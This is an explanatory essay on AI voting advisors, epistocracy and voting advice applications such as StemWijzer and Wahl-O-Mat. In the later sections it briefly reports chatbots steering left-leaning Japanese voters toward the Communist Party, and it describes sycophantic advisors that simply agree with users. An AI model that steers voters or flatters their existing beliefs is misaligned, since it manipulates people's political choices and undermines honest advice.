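# AI voting advisors as an answer to voter ignorance, and their risks

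## Voter ignorance, epistocracy and the tools that advise voters

An AI voting advisor is an AI system that explains electoral choices to a voter, matches the voter to parties, or recommends a vote, while the voter still casts the ballot. Interest in such systems comes from an old worry that many citizens vote without knowing much about the parties, candidates or policies. Some critics conclude that informed citizens should hold more formal power than the rest. With advisors, everyone would instead keep one vote, and software would supply some of the missing knowledge. Websites that compare a user's opinions with party positions have done part of this job since the 1990s, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can now attempt it in ordinary conversation.

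### Why voters stay uninformed

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation for voter ignorance in 1957, and it does not assume that voters are lazy or stupid. Learning about politics takes time and effort, and a single vote almost never changes an election, so individuals have no selfish reason to gather the information, as Atkinson and Saproza note in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For* (2026). This is called rational ignorance.

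For a purely self-interested voter, learning which party is better is worthwhile only if p × B is larger than C, where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is the benefit to her if the better party wins, and C is the cost of finding out which party that is. Suppose, using invented figures, that p is one in ten million, that the better government would be worth $10,000 to her over its term, and that she would need ten hours of reading, which she values at $20 an hour. Then p × B is a tenth of a cent and C is $200. The reading would be worthwhile only if her chance of casting the deciding vote were more than one in fifty, which might happen in a close contest among a few hundred people but not in a national election.

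This result assumes that the voter is selfish. If the better party would bring $100 to each of 50 million people, and the voter cares about all of them as much as about herself, the benefit grows to $5 billion and p × B to $500. The ten hours of reading then seem worthwhile if they are certain to turn a bad vote into a good one. If the chance of that is only one in four, the expected gain drops to $125 and she should again skip the reading. Whether a public-spirited voter has reason to study therefore depends on how much studying is likely to improve her choice. Many people also learn about politics for other reasons, such as enjoying it or feeling strongly about one side.

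### What voters know

Survey results look alarming or reassuring depending on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania tests Americans' knowledge of their constitution every year, and in 2026 a third of them could not name the three branches of government (Rozansky, 2026, *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*). The share who can name all three moves by a few points from year to year. It rose from 65% in 2024 to 70% in 2025, according to the center's *Americans' Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

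People score better on multiple-choice questions about current politics. Pew Research Center asked 5,195 American adults four such questions in September 2025 for *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*. Of those surveyed, 86% knew that a tariff is a tax on imported goods, 80% knew their governor's name, and 73% knew that Republicans controlled the Senate. The same share knew that Republicans controlled the House of Representatives.

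Scores varied widely around the average. Pew sorted its respondents into four groups by how much they take part in public life. In the least active group, 41% answered all four questions correctly, including 31% of those with no more than a high-school education. Among college graduates in the most active group, 83% did. Most of the gap came from people who answered "not sure", and no more than a tenth of any group picked a wrong answer on any question. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to build an advisor, since people who know they lack an answer have a reason to ask. But "not sure" partly measures willingness to guess, and Pew cites long-standing research in which men guess more readily than women.

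None of these questions tests whether voters know where the parties stand, which is arguably what they most need to know in the polling booth. The German evidence on this is more encouraging. In an interview with the University of Mannheim, the political scientist Marc Debus describes German voters as on the whole quite well informed about party positions, except where a party sent mixed signals. Voters can also rely on shortcuts. A party label or a newspaper's endorsement may lead someone to the choice she would have made after weeks of study. The law professor Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, accepts this but thinks the shortcuts no longer work well in the United States, because using them well takes some education, which Americans share unequally, and because people in a polarised country see a party label more as a sign of which side they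 belong to than of what the party would do for them. He proposes language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a replacement.

Researchers can test whether shortcuts suffice by measuring voter-party congruence, which is how closely a voter's policy positions agree with those of the party the voter supports. Earlier research that Atkinson and Saproza review found lower congruence among less informed voters, so shortcuts do not fully make up for missing knowledge.

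### Epistocracy

Epistocracy is any system that gives politically knowledgeable citizens more formal power than others. In one version, only citizens who pass an exam on political knowledge may vote. In another, everyone has at least one vote, and people who pass an exam or hold some qualification get extra votes. In a third, everyone votes as now, but a body of knowledgeable citizens can veto what the majority or its representatives decide. The philosopher Jason Brennan, the best-known contemporary defender of epistocracy, argues that uninformed voters harm everyone else.

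Rational ignorance helps to explain the appeal of epistocracy. If citizens have no incentive to learn, urging them to learn will achieve little, and an epistocrat would rather shift power to those who have already learned. The alternative is to reduce C. If a tool cuts the ten hours of reading to ten minutes, the cost at $20 an hour falls from $200 to about $3.30. That is still thousands of times the tenth of a cent that a strictly selfish voter expects to gain, so that voter would not bother. But ten minutes is easily worth it for the public-spirited voter, whose expected gain is $125. Whether quick advice can work therefore depends on how many voters have at least a little civic motivation or curiosity. Existing tools provide two decades of evidence on this.

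### What a voting advice application does

A voting advice application (VAA) is a website or app that compares a user's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates. One of the oldest is the Dutch StemWijzer. According to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*, it began in 1989 as a booklet with 60 quotations from election programmes and a scoring table, which readers used to find the party they had most in common with. ProDemos, a non-partisan civic education foundation partly subsidised by the Dutch government and parliament, still runs it.

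The current version of StemWijzer shows a user up to 30 statements. For the parliamentary election of October 2025, their subjects included house-building, migration and tax relief on mortgage interest, according to ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025). StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions* explain the procedure. The user answers "agree", "disagree" or "neither" to each statement, and can read the parties' own explanations of their positions. She then marks the issues that matter most to her and chooses at least three parties to compare. A party earns one point for each statement on which it gave the same answer as she did, or two if she marked the issue as important. StemWijzer lists the parties from most points to fewest, above a grid that shows where she and each party agreed. If the leading parties are within 5% of each other, she can answer three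 to five more statements in a "shootout".

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has offered since 2002, works in much the same way. It has 38 statements, such as "VAT should be lowered", and users can skip any of them. bpb's *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat* describes the result page, which has a bar chart showing the user's degree of agreement with each party. Users can then read the parties' reasons, compare up to three parties side by side, or change their own answers and see how the ranking changes. The design varies elsewhere. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, Switzerland's Smartvote matches voters with individual candidates, who fill in the same questionnaire, and Vote Compass, built by Canadian political scientists, usually appears in partnership with a media organisation.

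These tools are heavily used. Users completed StemWijzer more than 9.1 million times before the 2023 election and more than 8 million times before the 2025 election, the latter figure according to ProDemos' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Wahl-O-Mat reached 26 million uses for the federal election of February 2025, up from 21.3 million in 2021, and about 160 million since its launch, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). In Saxony-Anhalt, a state of about two million inhabitants, it reached one million uses, up from 488,000 ten years earlier, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026).

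Usage counts can overstate the number of users, because one person may fill in the same questionnaire several times, or several different ones. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) therefore uses post-election surveys, which ask a representative sample whether they used a voting advice application (VAA). The data cover 48 elections in 15 democracies. In 2023 the share of users was 20% in Switzerland and 68% in Finland, where official turnout was 72.6%. Use has grown in nearly every country and tends to be higher where more parties compete, perhaps because people turn to the tools when the choice is hard. Researchers usually add the question to a survey only once VAAs have become popular in a country, so the figures probably overstate how common the tools are in democracies generally.

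Many people will spend a few minutes on a questionnaire even though the expected benefit to themselves doesn't justify the time, but they are not representative of the electorate. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva found that a 60-year-old was about 20 percentage points less likely to use a VAA than a 30-year-old, and that the gap between people with only primary education and those with tertiary education was about the same. High interest in politics added 15 points to the likelihood of use. The influence of age and interest has weakened over two decades, but the typical user is still young, educated and interested in politics.

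### Four things an AI system might do

An AI system can do more for a voter than run a questionnaire, and its possible functions differ in how much of the decision they leave to her. Ines, an imaginary voter, is choosing between three parties and cares about three issues. Housing matters most to her, so it counts twice as much as each of the other two.

| Statement | Ines | Party A | Party B | Party C |
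|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower VAT | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Build more public housing (double weight) | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Admit fewer migrants | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Points | | 2 | 3 | 1 |

An AI voting advisor can explain a party's position. Suppose Ines asks why Party B opposes a VAT cut. The system answers that the party wants the revenue for its housing programme, and it may add what economists expect the cut to do to prices. It does not rank the parties, and Ines draws her own conclusion.

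*Match.* Ines enters her three opinions, and the system uses StemWijzer's rule to rank B first with three points out of four, then A with two and C with one. If she had not given housing double weight, A and B would have tied. Other rules can produce different rankings from the same answers.

*Recommend.* Ines asks whom she should vote for, and the system tells her to vote for B. It may have relied on the points alone or considered things no questionnaire covers, such as B's record in office or its chances of entering a coalition.

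The system could *vote as a proxy*. Ines hands over the decision, and the system works out what she would want and casts her vote for B. She may never learn what A and C offered.

The first three count as advice, since Ines can ignore everything she has heard and vote for C. A system that votes in her place is an AI proxy, which raises the separate question of who is exercising political power.

Matching and recommending are harder to separate in practice than in the example. Marschall and Schrenk's short account of Wahl-O-Mat presents it as a broad offer of information, not a simple recommendation to vote for someone. StemWijzer similarly includes a reminder for users who get an unexpected result that there may be very good reasons for choosing a different party. Atkinson and Saproza, however, describe VAAs as tools that suggest a vote, understandably, since a user who finds one party at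 the top of a list may well take it as a suggestion, whatever the makers intended.

### General-purpose chatbots and purpose-built advisors

Two kinds of AI system could perform any of these functions. People can ask a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, for voting advice, although it was not built to give it. A purpose-built advisor is made for elections and usually draws its answers from a fixed set of party documents or official texts. Some developers have also placed chatbots inside VAAs to rephrase ambiguous statements or supply background until the user understands the issue.

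General-purpose chatbots have the advantage that people already use them for other things, such as recipes and health questions. They also let a voter start with the issues she cares about, whereas the makers of a VAA choose the statements for her. But chatbots are much less transparent. Nobody can say with certainty why a chatbot named one party and not another, while anyone can recompute a StemWijzer result by hand. Unless a chatbot searches the web, its information may also end before the campaign begins.

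AI companies may not want their chatbots to advise voters. Before the American presidential election of 2024, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users asked. Atkinson and Saproza nevertheless found that the models they tried would usually name a party when pressed. For their main experiment, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxation, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. When they asked the model which party each person should vote for, it gave an answer for all of them.

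Voters can now get an answer easily, but an epistocrat would ask whether it makes up for what they don't know. Ines may not know which party wants to cut VAT, or she may not know what cutting VAT would do. Matching helps with the first kind of ignorance but doesn't correct her opinions, so if she favours the cut because she is mistaken about its effects, the ranking will reflect that mistake. Explanation could help with the second kind, provided that it is accurate and that the people who know least ask for it. Can such advice supply the knowledge epistocrats find missing in the electorate without taking anyone's vote away?

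## The epistocrats' case for giving informed voters more power

Epistocrats object to voter ignorance mainly because a vote is a form of power over other people. Someone who misjudges a party helps to choose a government for everyone, not only for herself. Jason Brennan developed this objection into a full argument in a 2011 article and then in his book *Against Democracy* (2016). He regards democracy as the best system so far, according to a summary in the University of Oslo's *Jason Brennan (Georgetown University)*, but he thinks it encourages citizens to stay ignorant and so leads to bad government.

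### The right to a competent electorate

Brennan asks readers to imagine five juries in murder trials. One ignores the evidence and refuses to read the transcript. Another relies on wishful thinking or conspiracy theories. A third tries to follow the case but cannot. A fourth convicts because it dislikes people of the defendant's race or religion, and a fifth because somebody bribed it. In *Finding the Epistocrats*, the philosopher Brian Kogelmann (2022) considers this the most compelling defence of epistocracy and thinks justice has obviously miscarried in all five trials.

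Brennan explains such cases with the competence principle from his paper *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if the people deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or make the decision in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The principle applies to how people decide, even if their decision is correct. Brennan gives the example of a doctor who chooses a drug by consulting a witchdoctor, who throws alphabet soup on a fire and reads out a drug's name. Even if the drug is the right one, the doctor has wronged the patient by taking such a risk. A good record is no excuse either, since a defendant whose jury ignored the evidence doesn't benefit from its care in other trials.

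The argument then moves from juries to voters:

1. Nobody may impose a high-stakes decision on others by force unless competent people make it in a competent way.
2. Elections impose such decisions. Voters choose who will tax, imprison and go to war, and people who voted the other way or cannot vote, such as children, have to live with the result.
3. Electorates often decide incompetently, in much the same ways as the five juries.
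4. Universal suffrage, as democracies now practise it, therefore violates a right that citizens have.
5. Taking power away from incompetent voters would reduce the injustice and probably lead to better policy, so a moderate epistocracy is better than democracy, even if it is not fully just.

David Estlund, a philosopher who defends democracy, accepts that some citizens know more than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. A nutritionist may know what someone should eat without having the right to decide it for them. Brennan replies that his principle only denies power to people who would use it incompetently, and gives experts no claim to it. He also rejects the objection that a single vote is too weak to wrong anybody. He argues that a vote is a share in the authority to choose rulers even when it doesn't change the result, and that discovering racists on a jury would undermine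 its verdict even if the other jurors were reasonable.

Brennan's jury analogy isn't enough to justify restricted suffrage, though. American courts draw potential jurors at random from the adult population and dismiss some for bias or certain kinds of incompetence, but they don't expect jurors to know the facts of the case beforehand. Witnesses and lawyers supply those during the trial. If a defendant's right to a competent jury is compatible with jurors who start out ignorant, a citizen's right to a competent electorate may be compatible with voters who start out ignorant but learn what they need before they vote. Voters, however, aren't required to sit through the evidence as jurors are. Brennan's 2011 article leaves room for a solution of this kind, because he compares only universal and restricted suffrage and allows that morality might require a third arrangement if both are unjust.

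### Do voters' mistakes cancel out?

Premise 3 would matter much less if a large electorate chose well even though most of its members knew little. Suppose a million people vote and 20,000 of them know which of two candidates is better. The other 980,000 choose as if by tossing coins, so their votes for the two candidates usually differ by fewer than 2,000. The informed 2% then decide the election, and the better candidate wins by about 20,000 votes. Political theorists call this the "miracle of aggregation".

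It depends on the mistakes being random. If the uninformed voters favour the worse candidate by just 52% to 48%, that candidate wins by 19,200 votes despite the informed minority. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that real voters err in the same direction. *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, his 2006 Cato Unbound essay based on his book of that title, cites a survey in which 41% of Americans believed foreign aid was one of the two biggest items in the federal budget. Only 14% said the same of Social Security, the public pension programme.

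Many policy questions have no answer to look up, so Caplan also compares the public's views with those of economists. When a survey asked whether "too many immigrants" was a reason the economy was not doing better, 47% of non-economists called it a major reason, while 80% of economists said it was not a reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race made the overall gap between economists and the public only mildly smaller, and adjusting for party and ideology made it slightly larger, so it is hard to blame the whole gap on economists' wealth or politics. Economists' views are still a less reliable standard than a budget table, because a profession can share a blind spot, and Caplan concedes that experts have been wrong before.

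Caplan also thinks that rational ignorance explains less than people suppose. Voters who merely lacked information would be undecided, he argues, but many are confident and become angry when contradicted. His argument fits opinions about policy better than knowledge of basic facts, since most people who missed Pew's questions chose "not sure". Caplan thinks people hold some false beliefs because they are pleasant. Blaming foreigners for economic trouble feels better than blaming ourselves, and being wrong does the voter almost no harm because one vote changes so little. A drinker may ruin his life by underestimating the dangers of alcohol, but a voter's mistake about immigration will probably not change how he lives.

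This is more discouraging for voting advisors than rational ignorance, because making it quicker to learn doesn't help when a voter would rather keep the belief she has. Caplan thinks experts can still persuade such voters with the right emotional appeal, but that advice is hard to reconcile with building a neutral advisor.

### From exams to simulated votes

Brennan suggests that a voter exam could take questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, or use the test that immigrants take to become citizens. He also mentions the Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science, which American pupils take for university credit. John Stuart Mill proposed plural voting, which gives some people extra votes, in the nineteenth century. Caplan suggests copying Britain before 1949, when graduates could vote in a university constituency as well as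 their own. Another option is an enfranchisement lottery, in which the state picks citizens at random and pays them to become competent before they vote.

Brennan's enlightened preference voting relies on an estimate of what the public would have wanted if it had been fully informed. Everyone votes, and the government makes the estimate by measuring how political knowledge affects people's choices while holding demographic characteristics constant. Political scientists already use this method in research. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends a version called modelled democracy. An invented referendum on a rent freeze, with 1,000 voters, illustrates the calculation.

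| Group | Voters | Support for the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who pass a knowledge test | 200 | 75% |
| Tenants who fail it | 400 | 90% |
| Homeowners who pass | 300 | 20% |
| Homeowners who fail | 100 | 40% |

Under universal suffrage, the freeze gets 610 votes, or 61%. The simulation assumes all 600 tenants would vote like the tenants who passed, and all 400 homeowners like the homeowners who passed. That gives 450 + 80 = 530 votes, or 53%, and the freeze still wins. A voter exam would count only the 500 people who passed. Of these, 150 tenants and 60 homeowners support the freeze, so it gets 42% and loses. Knowledge lowers support by eight percentage points, and the change in who can vote lowers it by another eleven.

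The simulation is fairer to tenants than the exam, but it assumes that people who failed would agree with those who passed if they learned more. The two groups may differ in age, temperament or many other ways, and a statistician can adjust only for differences that someone has measured. In a closer contest, the government could also declare a winner who had lost the actual count. Brennan would publish the raw data so that newspapers and political scientists could check the result, but most citizens would have to trust them.

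### Finding the competent voters

Kogelmann bases his objection on the two of Brennan's five juries that were neither ignorant nor confused. Citizens who know economics and reason well could still vote for racial segregation, or vote to give themselves the property of people who are not allowed to vote. Competent voters therefore also need moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it. An exam cannot detect that motivation, because anyone can claim to care about justice. Outward signs of it would not work for long either. If volunteers are unusually public-spirited and the government gives the vote to people who volunteer and pass the exam, others who want to vote will start volunteering too, and volunteering will become a weaker and weaker sign of good motives.

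Brennan could reply, drawing on his book, that most voters already support what they think is good for the country. Kogelmann examined the studies that Brennan cites for this. Many were not about voting, and some traced political attitudes to party loyalty or racial prejudice, which may be unselfish but are not moral motives. An epistocrat could still say that an electorate free of ignorance and irrationality would be an improvement, even if bigotry and corruption remained. Kogelmann answers that having fewer faults doesn't guarantee better results, since a car with two faults can crash more often than a car with five, but he admits that nobody has enough evidence to say which system would produce more injustice. In *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, the philosopher Adam Gibbons (2022) points out that democracy doesn't select voters for good motives either. Kogelmann has shown that an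 exam would be incomplete, but he hasn't shown that it would be worse than no exam.

The risk of abuse seems more serious, because a governing party could choose questions that its opponents' supporters tend to fail. Gibbons thinks epistocrats cannot reasonably ignore this problem and concedes that it may outweigh the benefits. Even honest examiners would have to decide which knowledge matters. Brennan's 2011 article describes a choice between a candidate who would help the economy but undermine civil liberties and one who would protect liberties but cause a recession. A reasonable voter might think the threat to liberty so grave that she could choose without knowing any economics. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who shares much of Brennan's worry about ignorance, suggests in *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019) that we may lack the knowledge to make epistocracy work well.

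An advisor that everyone may use doesn't have to sort citizens into competent and incompetent. But its makers have to decide which facts to present, so they have some of the same opportunities for abuse as the people who would write a voter exam.

### Who would pass the exam

Brennan expects that even an exam of his own design would favour people who are white, well-off, educated, employed and male. Critics fear that an electorate chosen this way would neglect everyone else. In the rent example, the exam cut the tenants' share of the electorate from 60% to 40%, which defeated the freeze.

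Brennan answers in 200-Proof Liberals' *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) that democracies have skewed electorates too, because advantaged people vote more often. He ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give the advantaged. Enlightened preference voting comes first and the enfranchisement lottery second, followed by universal suffrage with compulsory voting, then universal suffrage with voluntary voting. Plural voting is seventh and restricted suffrage last. This is a good defence of epistocracy in general, but in making it Brennan concedes that the objection is right about the voter exam.

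Kogelmann accepts that turnout is unequal. In the 2020 American election, 70.9% of eligible white voters turned out, against 58.4% of eligible non-white voters. But he thinks the right to vote protects even people who stay at home, because they may vote in the next election if a politician angers them. People denied the vote for failing an exam would not have that protection.

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, the political scientists Sean Ingham and David Wiens find a more general fault in the epistocrat's reasoning, which they compare to a mistake someone might make about statins. These drugs lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher average risk than those who don't, because they were already at greater risk. Political knowledge could work in the same way. Perhaps people in affluent social circles learn where the candidates stand because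 their friends admire such knowledge, but also pick up attitudes there that make them vote worse. Knowledge would then improve each person's vote, yet knowledgeable people might not vote better than others. Ingham and Wiens conclude only that we have no reason to expect an epistocratic electorate to choose better, not that it would choose badly.

Their distinction gives advisors an important advantage over exams. An exam helps only if people who already have knowledge vote better than the rest. An advisor gives knowledge to people who lack it, so the case for advisors needs only the weaker claim that knowledge improves the recipient's vote. That claim still needs evidence, because Ingham and Wiens make it true only by definition. They define "competence" as whatever knowledge and abilities raise the chance of voting correctly, and a particular fact about a party may not do that.

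### Knowledge and partisanship

Some critics doubt that knowledgeable citizens have better judgement. Gibbons sets out their case in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (2022) before arguing against it. People who know a lot about politics tend to be strong partisans, and partisans defend their beliefs as part of who they are. In experiments by the political psychologists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, participants who scored in the upper half on a 17-question quiz were more inclined to seek out arguments for their own side and put more time and energy into attacking those for the other side. Transferring power to knowledgeable citizens might therefore replace ignorance with dogmatism.

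Gibbons replies that such quizzes require little knowledge. One Italian study asked three questions, about the names of two office-holders and the size of a parliamentary chamber. We can learn little from its results about the specialists who might sit on an epistocratic council, although Gibbons concedes that nobody has shown specialists to be less biased. Taber and Lodge also found that participants in the bottom and middle thirds for knowledge held views about as extreme as those in the top third. Gibbons adds that closed-mindedness does little harm when someone's belief is true and the evidence against it is misleading.

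He notes that partisanship may come before knowledge. Committed people read more about politics and also defend their side harder, so the facts themselves need not cause the bias. Michael Hannon, one of the critics, likewise suggests that more knowledge may be counterproductive only for partisans. If so, an advisor could safely inform a voter who has no strong loyalties, while a committed partisan might use the same system to find arguments for their side.

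### Five tests for an AI voting advisor

An example in Brennan's 2011 article suggests that epistocrats need not regard everyone who votes on a machine's advice as ignorant. Sally knows nothing about the candidates, but she knows that her clever and reasonable sister supports some of them. If she also knows that her sister has good credentials, following her might be enough to make Sally a competent voter, even though she would fail an exam. An AI advisor could take the sister's place if it is reliable and the voter has reason to believe that it is. Michele Giavazzi (2024), however, argues in *Political Equality and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* that voters owe one another responsible conduct, such as forming an informed judgement, whether or not this improves the outcome. Copying an answer without thinking might fall short of that even when the answer is good.

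Nor does an advisor have to make every voter competent. Brennan is choosing the less unjust of two imperfect systems, so universal suffrage with good advice needs only to compare well with the epistocracies that someone could actually build. It probably won't cure bigotry or corruption, but Kogelmann's objection shows that an exam wouldn't screen them out either. To answer the rest of the epistocrat's complaint, an advisor has to pass five tests:

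1. **Reach:** Voters who know little about politics must actually use it. If only well-informed people do, the ignorant part of the electorate stays as it was.
2. **Information:** What it tells them must be true and relevant to their choice. Brennan wants voters to know what the candidates propose, how much influence they would have in office, and whether their policies would achieve what the voter wants. Accurate party positions cover only part of this.
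3. **Reasoning:** It must counter biased reasoning, for instance by getting voters to consider evidence they dislike. An advisor that supplies arguments for whatever its users already believe would make Caplan's problem worse.
4. **Vote:** It must change votes that rest on ignorance or error. Switching parties is not an improvement in itself, since many poorly informed voters already support the party they would choose if they knew more.
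5. **Shared error:** It must not push many voters towards the same mistake. Independent mistakes partly cancel, but those that come from a single advisor may not.

Losses at each stage can leave very little of an advisor's benefit. In a hypothetical electorate of a million, 400,000 people are poorly informed. A quarter of them use an advisor, and 60% of those users learn something true and relevant. A third of these accept it even though it conflicts with what they believed, and a quarter of those who accept it switch from a worse party to a better one. That makes 5,000 improved votes. If 300,000 better-informed people also use the advisor, it has 400,000 users in total. A flaw that moves 2% of them to the worse party would then worsen 8,000 votes, more than the 5,000 improved.

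## The case for AI advice with a universal vote

Optimists about AI advice accept most of what epistocrats say about voter ignorance, but they blame that ignorance on how democracies supply information and think technology could supply it better. Ross wants language models to replace the weakened shortcuts that voters rely on, and sets out what a replacement would have to do.

### A replacement for the party label

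Ross thinks a good shortcut must be easy to find, quick to use and effective, meaning it leads people to roughly the vote they would have cast with full information. A party label is easy to find and quick to use, but it is effective only for a voter who knows which policies the party stands for and how those policies would affect her. Ross cites a study by the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, in which using shortcuts raised sophisticated voters' chance of a correct vote by 20% and lowered poorly informed voters' chance by 21%.

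He imagines an app that would supply both missing pieces. Before a referendum on the minimum wage, a factory worker enters her income, job and living costs. The app estimates how the law would change her pay, how likely she is to lose her job, and what would happen to other workers in her state. A parent could ask the same app how a candidate's budget would affect class sizes at the local school.

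Ross suggests making these predictions with Bayesian statistics, which starts from an estimate and revises it as evidence arrives. In an invented example, economists' models imply that 6 in 100 such workers would lose their jobs because of the new wage, and the app gives this estimate as much weight as data on 100 people. The app then finds records of 300 similar workers in states that raised their minimum wage, 9 of whom lost their jobs because of the increase. The new estimate is (6 + 9) / (100 + 300), or 3.75%.

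It is hard to tell which job losses happen "because of it", since workers also lose jobs through recessions and imports, and economists have argued for decades about how to separate these causes. Ross concedes that predicting the effects of policies is much harder than the financial forecasting in which language models have shown promise, but argues that even a wide range of probabilities would leave voters better informed than they are now. That seems right as long as the app shows how wide the range is.

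He wants a public or non-profit body to run the system, with published data and a calculation that outsiders can reproduce, so he prefers fixed statistical rules to deep learning, whose workings nobody can fully explain. But language models are deep-learning systems too, so outsiders could check the app's arithmetic more easily than its reading of a manifesto.

### Uninformed voters and committed partisans

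Ross doesn't expect his app to inform every citizen. People would have to know it exists, learn to use it and have some idea of which policies affect them, and he admits that many lack the time or interest. Those who don't use it might still benefit, because politicians try to avoid doing things that voters would punish if they found out. An incumbent who won by 52% to 48% would lose if three voters in every hundred switched to her opponent. She might therefore drop a policy that hurts poor tenants, even if few of them open the app, because a rival or a journalist could use it to show them the damage. She could also use it to learn the needs of people who never write to her.

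Newspapers provide some evidence for this. In *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, cites a study by Snyder and Strömberg. They found that where American newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and legislators worked harder. If AI advisors had a similar effect, counting only the votes they improve would understate their value. But a newspaper also brings political news to people who bought it for the sports results, whereas an app informs only people who ask it about politics. Politicians in safe seats would also have little to fear from a few switching voters, and Ross's own figures suggest that there are many such seats. Incumbents won 2,812 of the 2,951 contested state legislative elections they ran in.

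Committed partisans may resist what the app tells them, and the early research that Ross reviews was discouraging. When Taber and Lodge gave people arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, knowledgeable participants with strong opinions became more extreme. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that correcting a false claim in a news report sometimes strengthened belief in the claim among the people most committed to it, which they called a backfire effect.

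Two later studies, with more participants and a wider range of issues, found no backfire. In another experiment, voters defended their preferred candidate at first but began to revise their opinions once somewhere between 13% and 28% of the information they received conflicted with their preference. Ross concludes that accurate information will either wear down partisans' resistance or at least help everyone else, and that partisans themselves may accept it on issues where they haven't taken sides. This is plausible for people who read what an advisor tells them, but a chatbot user can end the conversation, while participants in these experiments read what the experimenters chose.

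### Hall's four principles

Even a voter who keeps listening may hold mistaken opinions, so an advisor needs a policy for handling them. Hall, who discloses consulting work for Meta among others, proposes one in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026). His proposal was prompted by an experiment in which chatbots steered left-leaning Japanese voters towards the Communist Party. He rejects the extremes of an "enlightened absolutist", which would treat the voter's stated wishes as something to improve, and a sycophant, which would agree with whatever she already believed.

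Hall is also dissatisfied with what chatbots do now. When he asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in an American congressional election, it declined to recommend anyone, explained the procedure and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values. Hall considers this thoughtful but thinks it leaves voters with a summary of what candidates say about themselves. If a candidate claims to care about affordability, the chatbot reports the claim without checking the candidate's voting record.

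Hall's advisor would differ from StemWijzer, whose rule ranked Party B first for Ines, the imaginary voter who wanted more public housing. Suppose Ines now tells such an advisor that her rent is too high and asks which party to vote for.

Hall's first principle is to take the voter's values as she declares them. The advisor accepts that rent is her priority. It doesn't argue that she should care more about the climate, or guess from her age and postcode that something else really matters to her.

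The advisor then checks the parties' claims independently. Hall sees the lack of such checks as the biggest gap in current systems. Party B promises 50,000 public homes a year. The advisor finds that B promised 40,000 when it last governed but built 12,000, and that its current budget would pay for 20,000. Party A opposes public housing but says it would lower rents by letting private developers build more. The cities it runs have doubled the number of flats they approve.

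Ines doubts that private building helps people like her. Hall wants the advisor to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. The advisor gives her the best available research on whether new private flats bring down nearby rents, including findings she may not like, because that is a factual question. Whether a city should own homes even if private building would lower rents just as much is a question of values, so the advisor explains the trade-off and leaves the decision to her.

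The last principle is to admit uncertainty. Party C is new, so it has no record to check, and nobody knows whether B's likely coalition partners would pay for its housing plan. The advisor tells Ines this and doesn't fill the gaps with the parties' own slogans.

Ines's choice is harder now than when matching gave her a clear winner, but she knows that it depends on whether she wants public housing for its own sake or as a way to lower her rent. If she cares only about the rent, she might reasonably prefer A, which she could not have learned from any ranking based on her original answers.

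Independent checks require records. Since 2023, CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, has collected the speeches, votes and campaign contributions of California's elected officials in a free database, according to *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide*. Candidates for local office often have no such records, and Hall expects that advisors will have to admit ignorance most often in local races. Even with good records, someone has to decide which research is best and when a half-kept promise counts as broken.

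### Voters who can't say what they want

An advisor can rely on a voter's stated values only if she can state them. In *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay that imagines how Martian settlers might redesign democracy, Tantum Collins considers people who can't. Someone may want both lower taxes and better schools. A questionnaire would record both wishes and award points for each. An advisor could ask how much extra tax she would pay for smaller classes, or whether she thinks the government could find the money elsewhere, and then show her the evidence.

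Collins compares getting voting advice from an AI to seeing a doctor. A patient wants a treatment that is non-invasive, quick to recover from and almost free of side effects. The doctor explains that these goals conflict, finds out how much each matters to the patient, and makes a recommendation. People who can afford it get similar help from architects and investment advisors, but hardly anyone has it for politics. A voter wouldn't need to know policy terms to use an AI advisor, since she could start by complaining about potholes.

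Collins therefore argues against restricting the vote. People who know little about policy still know a great deal about their own lives and needs, and excluding them would lose that knowledge and give politicians less reason to care about them. Gibbons has replied to a related objection from the philosopher María Pía Méndez, that a well-informed but homogeneous group of voters would have no reliable way to learn what less informed citizens want. Conversation could instead help those citizens connect their needs with a party or policy. But Collins admits that it is hard to say where helping someone confront a contradiction becomes persuading her to adopt a new view.

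In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) argues that chatbots might also reach people whom ordinary voter guides do not serve. Detailed party platforms are hard to use without some prior knowledge. A chatbot can answer a very basic question at any hour, at the user's level and without making her feel judged. Many people already have one on their phones. Erikson reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so.

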